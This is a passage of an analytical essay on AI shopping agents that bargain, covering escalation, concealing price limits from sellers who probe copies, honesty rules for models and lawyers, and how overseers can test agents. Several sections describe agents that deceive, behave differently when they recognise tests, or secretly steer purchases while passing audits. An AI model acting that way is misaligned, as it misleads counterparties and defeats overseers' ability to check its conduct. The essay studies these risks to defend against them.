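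| Escalations allowed | Seller's prices, in order | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $30 |
| One | $90, $60 | $15 |
| Two | $100, $80, $60 | $10 |
| Five | $110, $100, $90, $80, $70, $60 | $5 |

With one escalation, the seller asks for $90 instead of the earlier $80 because it no longer loses the sale if it is refused. Even one free attempt halves the buyers' average surplus, but banning escalation loses every deal with a seller whose cost is above $60.

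The server could instead forward only some escalations to the principal, chosen at random, and end the negotiation with a seller whenever it doesn't forward that seller's offer or the principal refuses it. Suppose sellers know that it forwards 70% of escalations. A seller with a cost of $40 would then earn an average of 0.7 × $26.67, or $18.67, by asking for $80, which is less than the $20 it can earn by asking for $60. It therefore asks for $60, and the buyer in the example keeps $40. A seller whose cost is $65 can still escalate, but three in ten of those offers never reach the principal.

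This rule doesn't deter everyone. A seller whose cost is $50 earns only $10 at a price of $60, so it will escalate unless the server considers fewer than about half of all requests. The server also must make the random choice itself, because a principal who sees an $80 offer for an item worth $100 will want to accept.

Any cap on escalations should apply to the whole purchase rather than to each seller, since a seller could get around a per-seller cap by returning under another name. But then a single time-waster could use up all the escalations. Schelling raised a related problem when he asked whether there was any penalty for hiring someone to make insincere offers to test the other side. One solution is to require a deposit with each escalated offer, which the seller loses if it backs out after approval.

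To hide hesitation, the server can return every answer, including automatic refusals, exactly 24 hours after the request. Some offers will expire before then. If one in ten does, and each of those would have left the principal $20 better off, the delay costs an average of $2 per escalation. The delay also slows down a seller who wants to try several prices.

If there are several sellers, the principal can collect their offers and answer them together. Suppose offers of $75, $80 and $90 arrive before a 6 p.m. deadline and the principal approves the $75 one. The other two sellers can't tell whether their prices were above the principal's limit or just higher than a rival's. But the principal has to wait until 6 p.m. even if the first offer was good, and may lose that offer by waiting.

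The principal could also give the agent no authority and approve every deal, always after the same delay. A copy would then contain no price threshold to find. Project Deal had 186 deals with two sides each, so this would have meant about five approvals per participant. It would be impractical for a company that makes thousands of purchases a day.

### What the agent needs to know

Keeping information from an agent can make it a worse negotiator. In a later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to exchange, and each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports 201 participants. The agents' rankings of ten books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about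 the participants, not because they traded badly.

These agents lacked information about people's tastes, which a principal can supply without stating a price limit. But the shopping dialogues discussed earlier showed that a description of a consumer can be enough to estimate what they would pay. A principal that wants to hide its limit should therefore leave out details such as income and job unless the purchase depends on them.

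The agent can still trade off different features of a deal if it knows how much more it may pay for each. In the earlier example, the item was worth $100 to the buyer, and early delivery was worth another $20 and cost the seller $5. Suppose the buyer gives the agent only a firm limit of $60 and permission to pay $12 more for early delivery. A seller who tests a copy can find these limits, but not the $100 or the $20, because the copy doesn't contain them. The seller can then charge $72 for the item with early delivery, which earns it $27 instead of $20. The buyer pays $72 for something worth $120 and keeps $48 instead of $40.

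### Who is responsible for the deal

Escalation lets a person decide the largest deals and leaves a record of who approved them. It can also catch mistakes unrelated to price. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, which he would probably have noticed if the agent had asked him first. But someone who gets dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

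The seller may also try to bypass the agent and pressure the approver. Schelling describes a similar weakness in a contract that penalises a buyer for paying more than $16,000. The seller can go to the third party who would collect the penalty and offer them a small sum to release the buyer. To prevent this, the approver should deal only with the server and not take calls from sellers.

Sellers have reason to object if they don't know who has authority. One might spend an hour persuading an agent to pay $80, only to learn that someone else has to agree. The agent can avoid this by saying at the start that it needs approval for some prices. This tells a prober nothing that a copy wouldn't. (If the agent said that $60 was the most its principal would ever pay, it would be lying.)

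Anthropic is considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation and how agents might prove their authority, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. One idea is to give agents digitally signed documents that verify their users' instructions and objectives and the rules they must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. A seller could use such a document to confirm the agent's $60 authority without needing a copy of the agent. But if the document included the agent's full instructions, any limit in them would become public, so a principal who planned to use one would have another reason to keep the $100 out of those instructions.

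## What an honest agent may say to a probe

An agent that doesn't know the $100 figure can't lie about it. But any agent with a price limit has to respond when someone asks whether it would pay $65. Some responses protect the principal without misleading anyone, while others work only if the seller believes something false.

### Four ways to hide a value

Suppose again that the item is worth $100 to the principal and costs the seller $40. The agent has four ways to keep the seller from learning the $100 figure.

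| What the agent does | Example | Does it mislead the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to state a value | "I don't discuss what this is worth to my principal." | No |
| Follows a limit below the value | Refuses $65 in probes and in the real deal | No |
| States a false value | "This is worth $60 to my principal." | Yes |
| Answers probes differently from real offers | Refuses $65 in a probe but would accept it in the real deal | Yes, even if every sentence is true |

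An agent that refuses every price above $60 in every setting is following a policy, so a seller who tests a copy learns exactly what the live agent will do. The seller doesn't learn that the purchase is worth $100 to the buyer, but nobody told the seller that the $60 limit was the buyer's value. The agent can still lie through careless wording. "I won't pay more than $60" is true, but "it isn't worth more than $60 to us" is a lie.

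An agent that refuses $65 in probes but accepts it live can mislead the seller without saying anything false. A copy that answers "no" to what looks like a binding offer of $65 really has refused it. But the seller wrongly takes that answer as a sample of how the live agent behaves, as the agent's designer intended. An agent that replies to probes with "I only answer binding offers" also treats them differently, but the seller knows that the reply reveals nothing about the price.

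Random thresholds can make an honest copy disagree with the live agent. The copy might refuse $80 while the live agent accepts it, because each draws its own threshold. This misleads nobody as long as both use the same odds and the agent doesn't claim that its answers are fixed.

A principal can also lie through an honest agent. If the principal falsely writes in the prompt that the item is worth $60, the agent will sincerely repeat it, and anyone who reads the prompt will believe it too. The principal gets the same protection from the truthful instruction "you may pay up to $60".

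### What a misleading answer is worth

If half of all sellers test a copy first and the other half always ask for $80, a fixed limit of $60 earns the buyer $20 on average, as it did when half of sellers didn't read the agent's rule. An agent that only pretends to have this limit still keeps $40 when it buys from a tester, but it also accepts $80 from the others and keeps $20. It averages $30 per purchase, and the extra $10 comes entirely from deals with sellers who never ran a probe.

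Hiding a higher limit only works if the agent can recognise probes and sellers keep believing the copies. As in the earlier two-value example, it stops working once too many buyers do it. Here, sellers will ask for $80 once they think more than half of the buyers who seem to have a $60 limit are pretending. Buyers who really have a $60 limit then lose their deals. A seller who can return to $60 after a refusal has even less to lose by trying $80 first.

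### Imitating another kind of buyer

Game theorists have worked out how much a player can gain by acting as if it had different preferences. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models a leader that learns about a follower from its responses and plays a strategy suited to what it has learned. The buyer's side leads when a principal posts terms, but if a seller probes a copy and then names a price, the seller leads and the buyer's agent is the follower.

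In the main example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is either type A or type B, depending on black-market prices. If the ranger is elsewhere, a type A poacher gains 3 from area 1 or 1/3 from area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if caught. Against a type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average of 0. Against a type B, the ranger splits the time evenly. If a type A poacher behaves like a type B, the ranger splits the time evenly, and the poacher can attack area 1 and earn 1 on average. The ranger's own average falls from 1/2 to 0.

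In this model, the follower has to keep up the imitation after the leader has finished learning. The ranger can therefore defend against it by patrolling area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B would attack area 2. A type A imitating a type B then has to attack area 2 as well, where he loses on average, so he is better off being honest. If he could stop imitating at the last moment, he would attack area 1 and still earn about 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work, but their preliminary view is that the leader could still do at least as well as by playing one well-chosen strategy against every type.

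To keep up the imitation of a $60 buyer, a buyer's agent has to refuse $65 in the real deal too. It then behaves just like an agent whose limit really is $60. The gains in the model come from sticking to a policy, so the model doesn't cover an agent that refuses $65 in a probe and then accepts it in the real deal.

The model also assumes that there is a finite list of possible types, that the leader knows how common each one is, and that it commits in advance to a response to each. A seller in this position can resist imitation by committing to a price of $100, which pays if enough buyers value the item that highly. The imitators then gain nothing, and buyers with lower values go without. (A buyer who has already bound itself to a $60 limit is in a stronger position, because the seller's commitment comes too late to change what it will pay.)

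Gan and colleagues prove that even getting reasonably close to the leader's best defence is NP-hard when the follower could be one of many types, though it is manageable when there are few. In their simulations of random games, a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as one who faced a truthful follower. Deception can even help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation reassures the leader enough to cooperate, and both do better. But random games are a poor guide to haggling over a price, where every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller.

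### The best possible false preferences

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, drop the list of types and let the follower pretend to have any payoffs. In one of their games, a follower that would earn 0.1 by being honest can earn 1 by exaggerating how much it likes one of its options, which reduces the leader's payoff from 0.9 to 0.

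They prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower pretends that it would respond in ways that are bad for the leader to any strategy that might tempt the leader away from that outcome. To find the best outcome for itself, the follower works out, for each of its own possible actions, which leader strategy would benefit the follower most while still giving the leader its maximin payoff. Each of these problems is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The follower can also construct the false payoffs quickly, so the whole method takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate as the game gets larger.

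In the bargaining example, the seller can't guarantee itself any profit, because the buyer might refuse every price above cost. The buyer's best false value is therefore just above the seller's $40 cost. If the agent acts as though the item were worth $41, the seller asks for $41 and the buyer keeps $59. A public limit of $41 would earn the buyer the same $59. Either way, the agent has to refuse a real offer to sell at $42.

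The extra dollar is needed because at exactly $40 the seller would be indifferent between selling and not selling, and the follower can't control how the leader breaks a tie. Birmpas and colleagues show that, except in some games with tied leader payoffs, the follower can make its preferred outcome the only equilibrium through a similar concession, which can be arbitrarily small.

A careful leader might notice false answers that no consistent set of preferences could produce, such as a buyer that accepts $70 but refuses $50. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower loses nothing by having to stay consistent. An agent that pretends its value is $41 passes this check, since it accepts every lower price and refuses every higher one.

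The result depends on strong assumptions. The follower has to know the leader's payoffs, which here means the seller's cost, and must act on its false preferences for as long as the two interact. The leader has to accept what it learns as true. If the agent guesses that the cost is $40 when it is $55, its false value of $41 loses the deal, just as an honest limit of $41 would.

### How models behave when they bargain

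Language models make misleading statements in negotiations without special training. In the grocery negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 scored how honest each agent was about its own reservation price, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without lying, which is enough to protect a value honestly. When only one side knew both reservation prices, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models, close to the score for misleading but technically true statements. Outright lies were rarer, but in one negotiation a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its cost twice, once claiming a floor about $1 above its real one in a market where most items cost a few dollars.

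These agents gained little from being dishonest, since the informed side usually got less than half the surplus. The less honest models earned about the same on average as the more honest ones, but this doesn't show whether honesty lowers earnings, because each model bargained against a copy of itself. Whatever one side gained the other lost, so each model's average share was always close to half.

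Training for profit made the problem worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share, its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. The reward counted only the agent's surplus, with no bonus for deception. In negotiations where neither side knew the other's price, a single model that had learned both roles by bargaining against itself also became less honest as a seller, its score falling by 0.24 or 0.43 depending on the training method. These pairs also closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. The evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off, and a language model judged its honesty. It is still a reason to check honesty separately when training an agent to get better prices.

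In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) looked for the kind of imitation that the theory describes. A buyer who expected either high or low demand for a product bargained with a seller over how many units to order and what to pay. The seller knew that both kinds of buyer were equally likely but not which one it faced. Nine models played both sides in 2,160 negotiations, and the researchers classified the strategy behind each turn. High-demand buyers imitated the other type at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. Low-demand buyers tried to prove their type more often, at a rate of 64.7% compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers.

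Theory predicts this pattern, since a seller who thinks demand is low can't charge as much. It also predicts that impatient high-demand buyers have the strongest reason to pass for low-demand ones, but the models' imitation rate was lowest when buyers were impatient. Most high-demand buyers were also fairly open about their demand. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, close to the quantities that would have been best for each.

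Keeping up the imitation is expensive here too. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make and sold to the public for $60, and demand averaged 80 units for one type of buyer and 40 for the other. When demand is high, an order of 80 creates about $2,160 of surplus and an order of 40 creates $1,200. A high-demand buyer who imitates a low-demand one all the way to the contract therefore gives up about $960 of the two sides' combined gains to get a better price. High-demand buyers ordered 7.1% less than the efficient quantity, but Liang and Xu caution that this alone doesn't prove the buyers were imitating low-demand ones.

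### The dispute over bluffing

Philosophers and business scholars were arguing about price bluffs long before software did the bargaining. In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr compared business to poker, where players don't condemn a bluff because everyone knows bluffing is part of the game. In Carr's view, a false statement isn't a lie if nobody expects the truth.

Thomas Carson was less permissive in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993). He argued that it is usually wrong to misstate your bargaining position unless you have good reason to think the other side is misstating theirs. Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton similarly argued in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (1991) that people don't have to make large sacrifices to be honest with those they have no grounds to trust, but that negotiators should look for ways to make trust reasonable.

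Alan Strudler defended some deception about reservation prices in *On the Ethics of Deception in Negotiation* (1995). Two strangers can't safely tell each other their real limits, but they can make exaggerated claims that both know to discount, and use them to work towards a price that suits both.

Carr's and Strudler's defences are much weaker for answers to a probe. When a buyer says $60 is her final offer, the seller knows she may be bluffing. A copy's refusal is much stronger evidence of what the live agent will do, so a misleading one is more likely to deceive than an ordinary bluff. However, Carr's poker analogy doesn't help the prober much either, since players aren't allowed to look at each other's cards.

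### Price limits in lawyers' ethics

American rules for lawyers treat bluffs about price much as the defenders of bluffing do. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rule 4.1(a), quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, bars a lawyer from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law to a ...". But under the rule's official commentary, some statements in negotiation by convention don't ordinarily count as material fact, including estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept. Todd writes in a District of Columbia Bar column that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

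The law firm Stinson discusses a case very close to that of the buyer's agent. It asks whether a lawyer negotiating to buy a company, with permission to pay $15 a share, may say that $12 is "all I will offer." Its answer refers to the same commentary, under which such a statement is ordinarily not one of material fact.

The convention doesn't cover every useful lie. *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) discusses an ethics opinion in which a lawyer gives a false figure for a cost that the lawyer knows is only $20 per employee, which is a false statement of material fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* draws the line at specific claims that someone could verify. By that standard, an agent's "$60 is as high as I'll go" might pass as posturing even if it is false, but "another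 seller has offered me this for $55" would not if there is no such seller.

Under a comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, a lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts. Some states are stricter about what lawyers do say. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* omits the word "material", so it bans any false statement of fact. Under its comments, a partly true but misleading statement can also amount to a misrepresentation.

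These rules bind lawyers and were not written with copied software in mind. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* notes that the ABA's version is only a model, though most states base their own rules on it. The exception for price limits also rests on generally accepted conventions of negotiation, and no such convention exists yet for testing a copy of someone's agent. A lawyer who designed an agent to give misleading answers in tests therefore couldn't safely assume that the exception applied. McDermott (2016) questions whether the rule is properly calibrated even for negotiation between people.

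### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build the models can set a higher standard than the bar does. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude that it should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including people on the other side of a deal. This also covers false impressions that Claude creates on purpose with technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may still openly decline to answer. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to uses such as role-play that a user has set up.

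Under this standard, Claude may keep the $100 figure private and hold to a $60 limit. It may not tell a seller that the item is worth only $60, even though a lawyer often could. It also may not refuse $65 in a probe to make the seller think it would refuse $65 in the real deal. The two Claude models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment fell well short of this standard, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.09 when only they knew both prices.

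OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has had five main values since October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives one of them as "Be honest and transparent". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that this includes transparency about what the model does and doesn't know. Another value is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation of the framework. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that this means understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want, within limits that OpenAI sets.

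These two values can conflict for a buyer's agent, because its user wants a low price and a convincing lie to the seller might get one. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to Infobae, the update also added a principle about following relevant social norms. This might seem to permit ordinary bluffing, which many people accept when they haggle. It gives less support to misleading a prober, for the same reason that the lawyers' exception does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully live up to the document.

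A developer or principal can keep an agent from having to choose between honesty and its user's interests by giving it a limit that it can state truthfully. For example, an agent authorized to spend up to $60 can say so when someone asks how high it can go.

### Does a prober forfeit honest answers?

A principal might object that probers don't deserve this much consideration, because someone who forges a binding offer to trick a copy has lied first. Carson's view allows a negotiator to answer one misstatement with another, and Dees and Cramton wouldn't ask the principal to make a large sacrifice for someone who has shown they can't be trusted.

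This argument doesn't apply to every probe. A seller who openly asks a hosted model "would you pay $65?" hasn't deceived anyone. Alice has a good reason to test an AI money manager before trusting it with $100,000, and she needs accurate answers. If a company offers a copy of its agent for testing, it has invited people to rely on the results. In all these cases the agent may decline to answer, but if it does answer, it should be honest, because the prober has done nothing to forfeit an honest answer.

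The argument is more convincing for forged offers, and most convincing when the prober has stolen the copy. Such a prober would have little right to complain about a false answer. But an agent that gives misleading refusals whenever it is suspicious will also mislead some honest sellers, who would have reason to complain. It will sometimes mistake them for probers, just as the models in OpenAI's study sometimes mistook real use for a test. And if sellers learn that copies often lie about their limits, they will stop believing buyers whose limits are real.

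The extra $10 per purchase that pretending earned in the earlier example depended on half the sellers not knowing the agent's limit. A principal that objects to giving up this money because other people snoop can do better by publishing a binding $60 limit, if sellers read it. When every seller with a cost of $40 does, they all ask for $60 and the buyer keeps $40 each time, compared with the pretender's average of $30. Where sellers don't read posted terms, honesty does cost the principal money, but the forfeiture argument still doesn't remove the harm that pretending does to honest sellers and other buyers.

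An agent can protect itself without misleading anyone by giving the same reply to every offer it can't verify: "I can't confirm that this offer is binding, so I won't respond to the price." This reply is true whether or not the seller is honest, and it reveals nothing about the $100.

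## Keeping the agent testable by its overseers

An overseer is a developer, auditor or regulator entitled to check how the agent behaves. Overseers test the agent much as a prober does, by running copies, resetting them and describing purchases that nobody intends to make. They may want to know whether the agent keeps to its spending limit, invents rival offers, treats some sellers worse than others or obeys instructions hidden in a seller's message. Any defence that stops a prober's questions can stop an overseer's too. For example, if the agent tells probers "I can't confirm that this offer is binding", overseers will get the same reply.

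Overseers have reason to worry about software that behaves differently in tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of some Volkswagen diesel cars, which contained software that detected emissions tests. A buyer's agent that refuses $65 in a probe but accepts it in a real deal also behaves differently when tested, even if its designer only wanted to fool sellers.

### What each defence does to a test

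Posted terms make an agent easier to test. If the terms set a limit of $60, the overseer knows the right answer to every offer in advance, so a single wrong answer reveals a fault. The overseer could try every whole-cent price from $40 to $100, which would take 6,001 trials and cost about $66 at the earlier estimate of 1.1 cents each.

With a random threshold, the overseer has to estimate how often the agent accepts each price. To estimate a true rate q to within m with 95% confidence, the overseer needs about 1.96² × q(1 − q)/m² independent trials. For a rate near one half, that is about 385 trials for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 9,600 for a margin of 1 point.

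The trials also have to be independent. If a copy draws one threshold per session, the overseer has to start a new session for each trial, or find each session's threshold by binary search, as a prober would. With binary search, about 740 sessions of seven probes each are enough to estimate the acceptance rates at all prices at once to within 5 percentage points.

Comparisons take more trials. Suppose a regulator suspects that the agent accepts a price of $80 less often from small shops than from large chains. The regulator needs about 1,570 trials with each kind of seller to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points.

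Rare faults take many trials to detect, even if the agent's price rule is fixed. If an agent invents a rival offer in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing no case in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, so overseers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| What the overseer wants | Independent trials | Cost at 1.1 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate near one half, within 5 points | 385 | $4 |
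| Acceptance rate near one half, within 1 point | 9,600 | $106 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once | 3,000 | $33 |
| 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault at least once | 300,000 | $3,300 |

These costs are for single replies, and tests that need a whole conversation cost several times as much. Even if an agent shows no faults in 3,000 trials, its fault rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 faults a year if it makes a million purchases a year.

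An overseer who can set the agent's random numbers can learn the acceptance rate at $80 to within one percentage point from seven probes instead of 9,600 trials, as could a prober with the same control. To check for bias, the overseer can test the copy against a small shop and then a large chain, using the same random number both times. If ordinary code makes the decision, any difference in the answers comes from the seller's identity, not luck.

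An agent that refuses hypothetical offers gives testers no answers. Refusing can also make a test result look better than it is, because an agent that declines every unverified offer never breaks its limit in a test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports a similar warning from Anthropic that refusal rates alone give an incomplete picture of a model's safety. A test report should therefore count "no answer" separately from "refused because the price was too high".

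The overseer can still get answers by making real offers for cheap items, but each purchase gives only one answer. With $10 items, 9,600 answers could involve up to $96,000 of goods.

If the principal doesn't give the agent the item's value, the overseer can still test what a copy does with its $60 of authority. Above $60, the copy only asks for approval, and the overseer can play the approver and check that the copy obeys. But a server or a person now makes the decisions above $60. The overseer can test the server's code, but it can't reset a human approver, who will probably become suspicious after a few dozen strange requests.

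Misleading answers to probes do the most damage. Suppose an agent behaves properly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 84% of tests, about the highest rate in OpenAI's study. A fault that occurs in 10% of real deals would show up in only 1.6% of tests. To detect a fault that occurs once in 1,000 real deals, the overseer would need about 18,700 trials instead of 3,000. If the agent recognises every test, more trials make the overseer's estimate look more precise, but it remains wrong.

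### An agent that can't tell tests from real deals

An agent that is unsure whether it is in a test can be easier to oversee, even if it is trying to deceive the tester. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an overseer who must decide whether to deploy an AI that may have its own goals. The overseer can only run tests that look exactly like the real task and erase the AI's memory after each one. The overseer can't punish the AI or restrict what it does once deployed.

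Suppose a shopping agent may secretly favour a partner store. A disloyal agent gains 9 if it steers a real purchase to the partner, loses 1 if it makes a real purchase honestly, and gets 0 if the overseer never deploys it. If it can recognise tests, it behaves honestly in all of them and steers the real purchase, so the overseer can't use the tests to tell whether it is loyal.

If the agent can't recognise tests or remember earlier ones, it has to behave honestly with the same probability, p, every time. Suppose the overseer deploys it only after N clean tests. It passes them all with probability pᴺ and then earns 9(1 − p) − p on average, so its expected payoff is pᴺ(9 − 10p). This is highest when p = 0.9 × N/(N + 1). Complete honesty would get the agent deployed at a loss of 1, while never being honest would earn it nothing because it would fail the tests.

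| Clean tests required | How often a disloyal agent behaves honestly | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then steers the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

Chen and colleagues call the falling pass rate the screening effect. The other benefit, which they call the disciplining effect, is that even a disloyal agent that passes the tests will often behave honestly in the real task. More tests make a disloyal agent more careful in each one, but Chen and colleagues prove that this added care never makes up for the extra chances to catch it.

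Sometimes the overseer does better by using tests to discipline disloyal agents than by rejecting them. Suppose it gains 0.25 from an honest purchase and loses 1 from a steered one, so an agent is worth deploying if it is honest more than 80% of the time. Suppose also that a disloyal agent is willing to be honest up to 90% of the time. The overseer can run a very large number of tests and deploy any agent that behaves honestly in just under 90% of them. Disloyal agents will then aim for about 90%, and each will be worth 0.125 on average to the overseer, which would get nothing from rejecting them.

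This works only if the overseer can commit to its pass mark. An agent that is honest 85% of the time is still worth deploying, so an overseer that is free to reconsider will deploy it. Disloyal agents that expect this have less reason to behave well. Without commitment, the overseer can still screen, but it does no better than by deploying only loyal agents. A consumer regulator would probably reject an agent that steers one purchase in ten anyway, so screening matters more here.

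Even if an agent sees some clues about whether a deal is real, an overseer who runs enough tests catches almost every disloyal agent, as long as each clue that appears in real deals also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. A bargaining agent's defences can easily break this condition. If every real offer carries a signature from the principal's server and no test ever does, a disloyal agent can use the signature to work out exactly when it can safely misbehave.

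Overseers who can't erase the agent's memory can instead hide how many tests there will be. Suppose the overseer picks a number from 0 to 99 at random, runs that many tests and deploys the agent if it passes them all. The disloyal agent in the example does best to misbehave at its first opportunity, which is the real purchase only one time in 100. But the overseer must commit to deploying the agent untested if the number is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that without this kind of commitment, testing an agent that remembers everything is no better than deciding without tests.

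The model assumes that overseers can simulate a task convincingly and tell whether the agent did it properly. Both conditions hold fairly well for a single price decision but may not for a six-month supply contract, because overseers would have to invent months of messages, deliveries and disputes, and judge whether the agent handled them well.

An overseer testing a copy for disloyalty needs it to answer as the live agent would, but that also helps a counterparty use a copy to find a loyal agent's price limit. If the limit is binding, the agent can answer overseers and counterparties truthfully, because neither can make it pay more than the limit.

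### Access reserved for overseers

An agent that reveals what it would accept only to overseers needs a way to recognise them, or a prober can claim to be one. Auditors could start each session with a secret password, but their tests would then show only how the agent treats people who have the password.

A better approach is to have software outside the agent recognise the overseer. The provider's gateway, which marks binding offers, can check an auditor's credentials, give the auditor's test offer the same marker as a real one so that the agent sees no difference, and cancel the deal before any money moves. To avoid deceiving anyone, the provider should tell everyone, including the agent, that the marker means an offer came through the gateway and that up to one marked offer in 100 is an audit.

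Audits at this rate wouldn't make the agent reluctant to trade. In the earlier example, an agent needed to be at least 95% sure that an offer of $99 was real before accepting it, and here it can be 99% sure. An auditor's test also doesn't affect what any seller will later charge, so the agent gains nothing by refusing it.

The number of audits depends on how many marked offers the agent receives. At a rate of one audit per 100 marked offers, an agent that receives a million a year gets about 10,000 audits, enough to measure an acceptance rate to within a percentage point. An agent that receives 1,000 gets about ten, which might catch a common fault but not a rare one.

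Someone who stole an auditor's credentials could also use them to probe for buyers' price limits. Capping the number of questions wouldn't help much, because an auditor needs hundreds to estimate an acceptance rate, while a prober can find a fixed threshold in seven. The gateway should instead control whose purchases an auditor can test. A prober needs access to a particular buyer's agent, but an auditor can check whether the agent obeys its limits by inventing a buyer with a limit of $60. The invented buyer needs a plausible purchase history, or the agent may recognise the test. Auditors could also replay completed purchases with the buyers' permission, provided the old limits don't reveal current ones.

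AI developers already give some evaluators access that the public lacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to study that information, publish their conclusions, and hold no shares in the company.

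The public then has to rely on the evaluators' judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where important evidence was missing. But the assessment also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one. The same problem could arise with a bargaining agent if its auditor is allowed to publish the conclusion that the agent follows its rules, but not the deals that support it.

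### How much present tests can establish

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to draw firm conclusions about a model's behaviour. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

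This was a fairly light review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and written before the company granted the deeper access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

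Testing is difficult partly because models may recognise tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

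In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. There is no agreed way to measure whether increasingly capable AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra worries that standards can't develop if everyone must rely on judgments they can't examine.

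None of this work is about haggling, and overpaying for a bicycle is far less serious than a catastrophe. But the same models do both haggling and higher-stakes work. Training a model to notice tests and hide its behaviour from sellers makes the already weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere harder to trust. The reviewers were also reassured mainly by the models' limited capability, which will be less of a reassurance as models improve.

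### Inspecting the rule and the code

If ordinary code compares each offer with a threshold, an overseer can read the code and see what it does at every price, without asking the agent anything. Letting overseers read the code doesn't weaken an honest defence, though it would undermine one that gives misleading answers. Posted terms are already public, a random rule works as long as its key stays secret, and code that requests approval doesn't contain the item's value.

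The auditor also has to know that the code it inspected is the code the live agent runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses running AI agents in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer's processor. The hardware can sign evidence of which program is running there, a process called remote attestation. An auditor could approve one version of an agent's pricing code, and the principal's payment account could reject purchases from any other version.

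This works much better for the pricing code than for the language model that handles the conversation. Attestation can confirm that the live model has the same weights as the one the auditor tested, but nobody can tell from those weights whether the model will invent a rival offer. Chen and colleagues assume that an overseer can't observe an AI's preferences directly, because researchers don't yet have the tools. So the overseer still needs to test the model in conversation or examine its real conversations.

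### Checking real deals afterwards

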